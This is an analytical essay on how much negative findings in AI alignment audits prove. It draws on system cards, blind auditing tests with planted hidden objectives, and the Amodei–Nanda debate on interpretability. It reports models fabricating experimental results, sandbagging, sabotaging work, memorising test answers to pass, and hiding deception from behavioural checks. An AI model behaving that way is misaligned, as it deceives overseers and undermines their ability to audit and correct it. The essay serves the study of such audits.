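A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a search of the model's internals. An AI investigator read transcripts with the help of a natural language autoencoder and looked for places where the model's activations suggested something the model hadn't written.

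The search found a coding session in which the model wrote that its new strategy for a game "wins decisively" in its runs, although it could not run anything. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations included the phrase "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anthropic lists ten such patterns, including cases in which the model seemed to know that it was breaking a rule. The company judged that none of them indicated a significant misalignment concern and that they were consistent with earlier models. The negative finding is therefore a judgement about how serious these patterns were.

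Anthropic qualifies the finding by noting that all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so later training could have changed what they showed, and that behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning. The search is therefore useful for explaining suspicious behaviour, but much less likely to find a bad motive behind behaviour that looked fine, where inspecting the internals would help most.

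The card's summary of findings also includes the claim that the model "shows little signs of sandbagging". This claim came only from what Anthropic calls a lightweight audit of transcripts, but it appears directly beneath the results about internals, so a reader could easily assume that it came from them. The audit covered 500 transcripts from tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests. An AI grader rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging.

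If the grader caught every case, these samples would limit the rate of sandbagging to about 0.6% of the first kind of transcript and 1% of the second. If it caught half, the limits would double. The card doesn't give the grader's sensitivity, and deliberate failure can look just like honest failure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier blind test, human auditors could not identify sandbagging models from their inputs and outputs alone.

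Some negative findings are comparisons with an earlier model, and they are only as reassuring as the assessment of that model. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties", having assessed the earlier Claude Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, and said that external evaluators had caught recent cases that its own evaluations had missed. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* similarly argues that some reassuring conclusions in that card rest on comparisons or tests that the card's own findings put in doubt, though it doesn't argue that the model is unsafe.

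The February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 presents no evidence of dangerous coherent goals, and in it Anthropic also wrote that it did not believe the model had any. Anthropic added that it did not believe the model was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Lin and Liu want researchers to state assumptions like this one, because reviewers such as METR can then question them.

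### Blind tests with planted objectives

Researchers can estimate an audit's sensitivity by planting an objective or behaviour in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test with four human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) repeated it with AI agents. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. Sheshadri and colleagues built the largest set, 56 models each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests.

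| Test | Who searched, and with what access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Three human teams with the model's internals and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| Marks and colleagues | One human team that could only query the model | 0 of 1 |
| Anthropic | One AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% of runs |
| Anthropic | Many such agents, with their findings combined | 42% |
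| Treutlein and colleagues | An AI agent alone | 1 of 3 saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | A human reviewing the agent's transcripts | 3 of 3 saboteurs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | An AI agent that could only chat with the model | 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same agent with the most helpful extra tool | 58.0% of runs |

The human results are encouraging, but they come from only four teams. Three succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Access to the model's internals and data seemed important, but only one team worked without it.

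The agents' results show that repetition may add little. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, four runs have a 43% chance of at least one success. Combining many agents gave about the same success rate. This may be partly because the agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so they probably often failed in the same way. The combining step could also have missed a right answer. Anthropic had used the same planted objective while developing the agents, so even these rates may be too high.

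Treutlein and colleagues found that evidence can be lost in a summary. Their agent produced about 2,100 transcripts per model and almost always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts. But for two of the saboteurs, the overall report did not mention the sabotage, and the average scores looked like those of the harmless models. An average can hide a few bad transcripts. If 2,080 hypothetical transcripts scored 2 out of 10 for bad behaviour and 20 scored 9, the average would be only 2.07. The human auditor, Bowman, found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An audit that reports a negative finding should therefore include the worst cases as well as the average.

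Bowman classified all five models correctly within two hours and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs. But the saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage, so the test provides little evidence about models that are. Even for these easy targets, catching three saboteurs out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37%.

In the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, the most helpful tools used a second model to write many varied prompts for the target, without looking inside it. Interpretability tools helped with some models and not others. On models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% under one kind of further training, but lowered it slightly under another. Average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest.

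The sensitivity of a search depends on the investigator as well as the instrument. The agent often found relevant evidence but still missed the behaviour. One model wrote code that passed its tests by memorising the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed latents for competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the memorisation. In another case, latents about regulation led the agent to a model's bias against regulating AI. It found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder, compared with 1 of 16 without it.

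These results may overstate or understate how well real audits work. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges by itself. They also allowed their investigator ten guesses per run, which would make success easier than in a real audit. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools.

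### Amodei and Nanda on reliable detection

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models, with "a high probability of identifying a wide range of issues", including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and he gives Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His main argument is that behaviour is a poor guide to deception, because a deceptive model may behave well when people are watching. He compares relying on behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

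Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that its proponents apply a double standard, because they correctly see that behavioural tests can miss deception but overlook equally deep problems with searching a model's internals, such as superposition and the errors of current tools. One of his reasons is that a negative is hard to prove. If a search finds no circuit for deception, he asks, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He doubts that researchers could say whether they need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model.

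To get round this, a commenter proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This would turn the negative finding into a guarantee by construction, because anything hidden in the remaining 0.1% would no longer run. Another commenter replied that explanations so far had accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models researchers had tried to explain. A further objection was that the "understood" part could still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strengths of its latents.

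The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Amodei wants a scan that finds most problems. Nanda doubts that any current approach can provide high reliability against superintelligence, and he tentatively sets high reliability at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A scan that found 95% of problems would fit Amodei's description but fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda also thinks interpretability is worth using alongside other methods because it may catch what they miss. He is not very confident in his forecast, since a change in research methods or large numbers of AI researchers could overturn it.

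They still disagree about whether internals deserve a special role. The blind tests seem to support Nanda's view, since Sheshadri and colleagues' best tools worked through prompts. But a commenter on his essay pointed out that companies work much harder to make their models appear friendly than researchers do with their test models. Prompting may therefore work less well on real products than in research, and internals may be the more reliable source there. Only tests on models with more realistic training could settle this.

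Later work has moved mostly towards Nanda's position. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". By December 2025, Nanda was arguing in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for methods that researchers can test on today's models, instead of a complete understanding. Lindsey's update shows Anthropic's team moving the same way. The company's September 2026 search of Mythos 5.1 found real problems, but searching flagged transcripts from an early snapshot still falls far short of Amodei's scan.

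How reliable a search has to be depends on what people plan to do with the result. Suppose that $q$ is the probability that a dangerous trait is present despite a negative finding, $H$ is the harm that a safeguard would prevent if so, and $C$ is the cost of keeping the safeguard. Dropping it makes sense only if

$$qH < C.$$

If $q$ is 5%, dropping the safeguard is reasonable when the harm would be ten times the burden of keeping it, but not when the harm would be a hundred times that burden. For a possible catastrophe, even a very small $q$ may be too large, and nobody can yet estimate $q$ well for goals that a model develops by itself.

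A weaker negative finding can still support a smaller decision, such as where to search next or whether to release a model with its other protections in place. The risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists internal monitoring and security controls alongside the audits. Those measures might still limit the damage if the audits missed a dangerous goal, so the same negative finding would be much weaker grounds for removing them.
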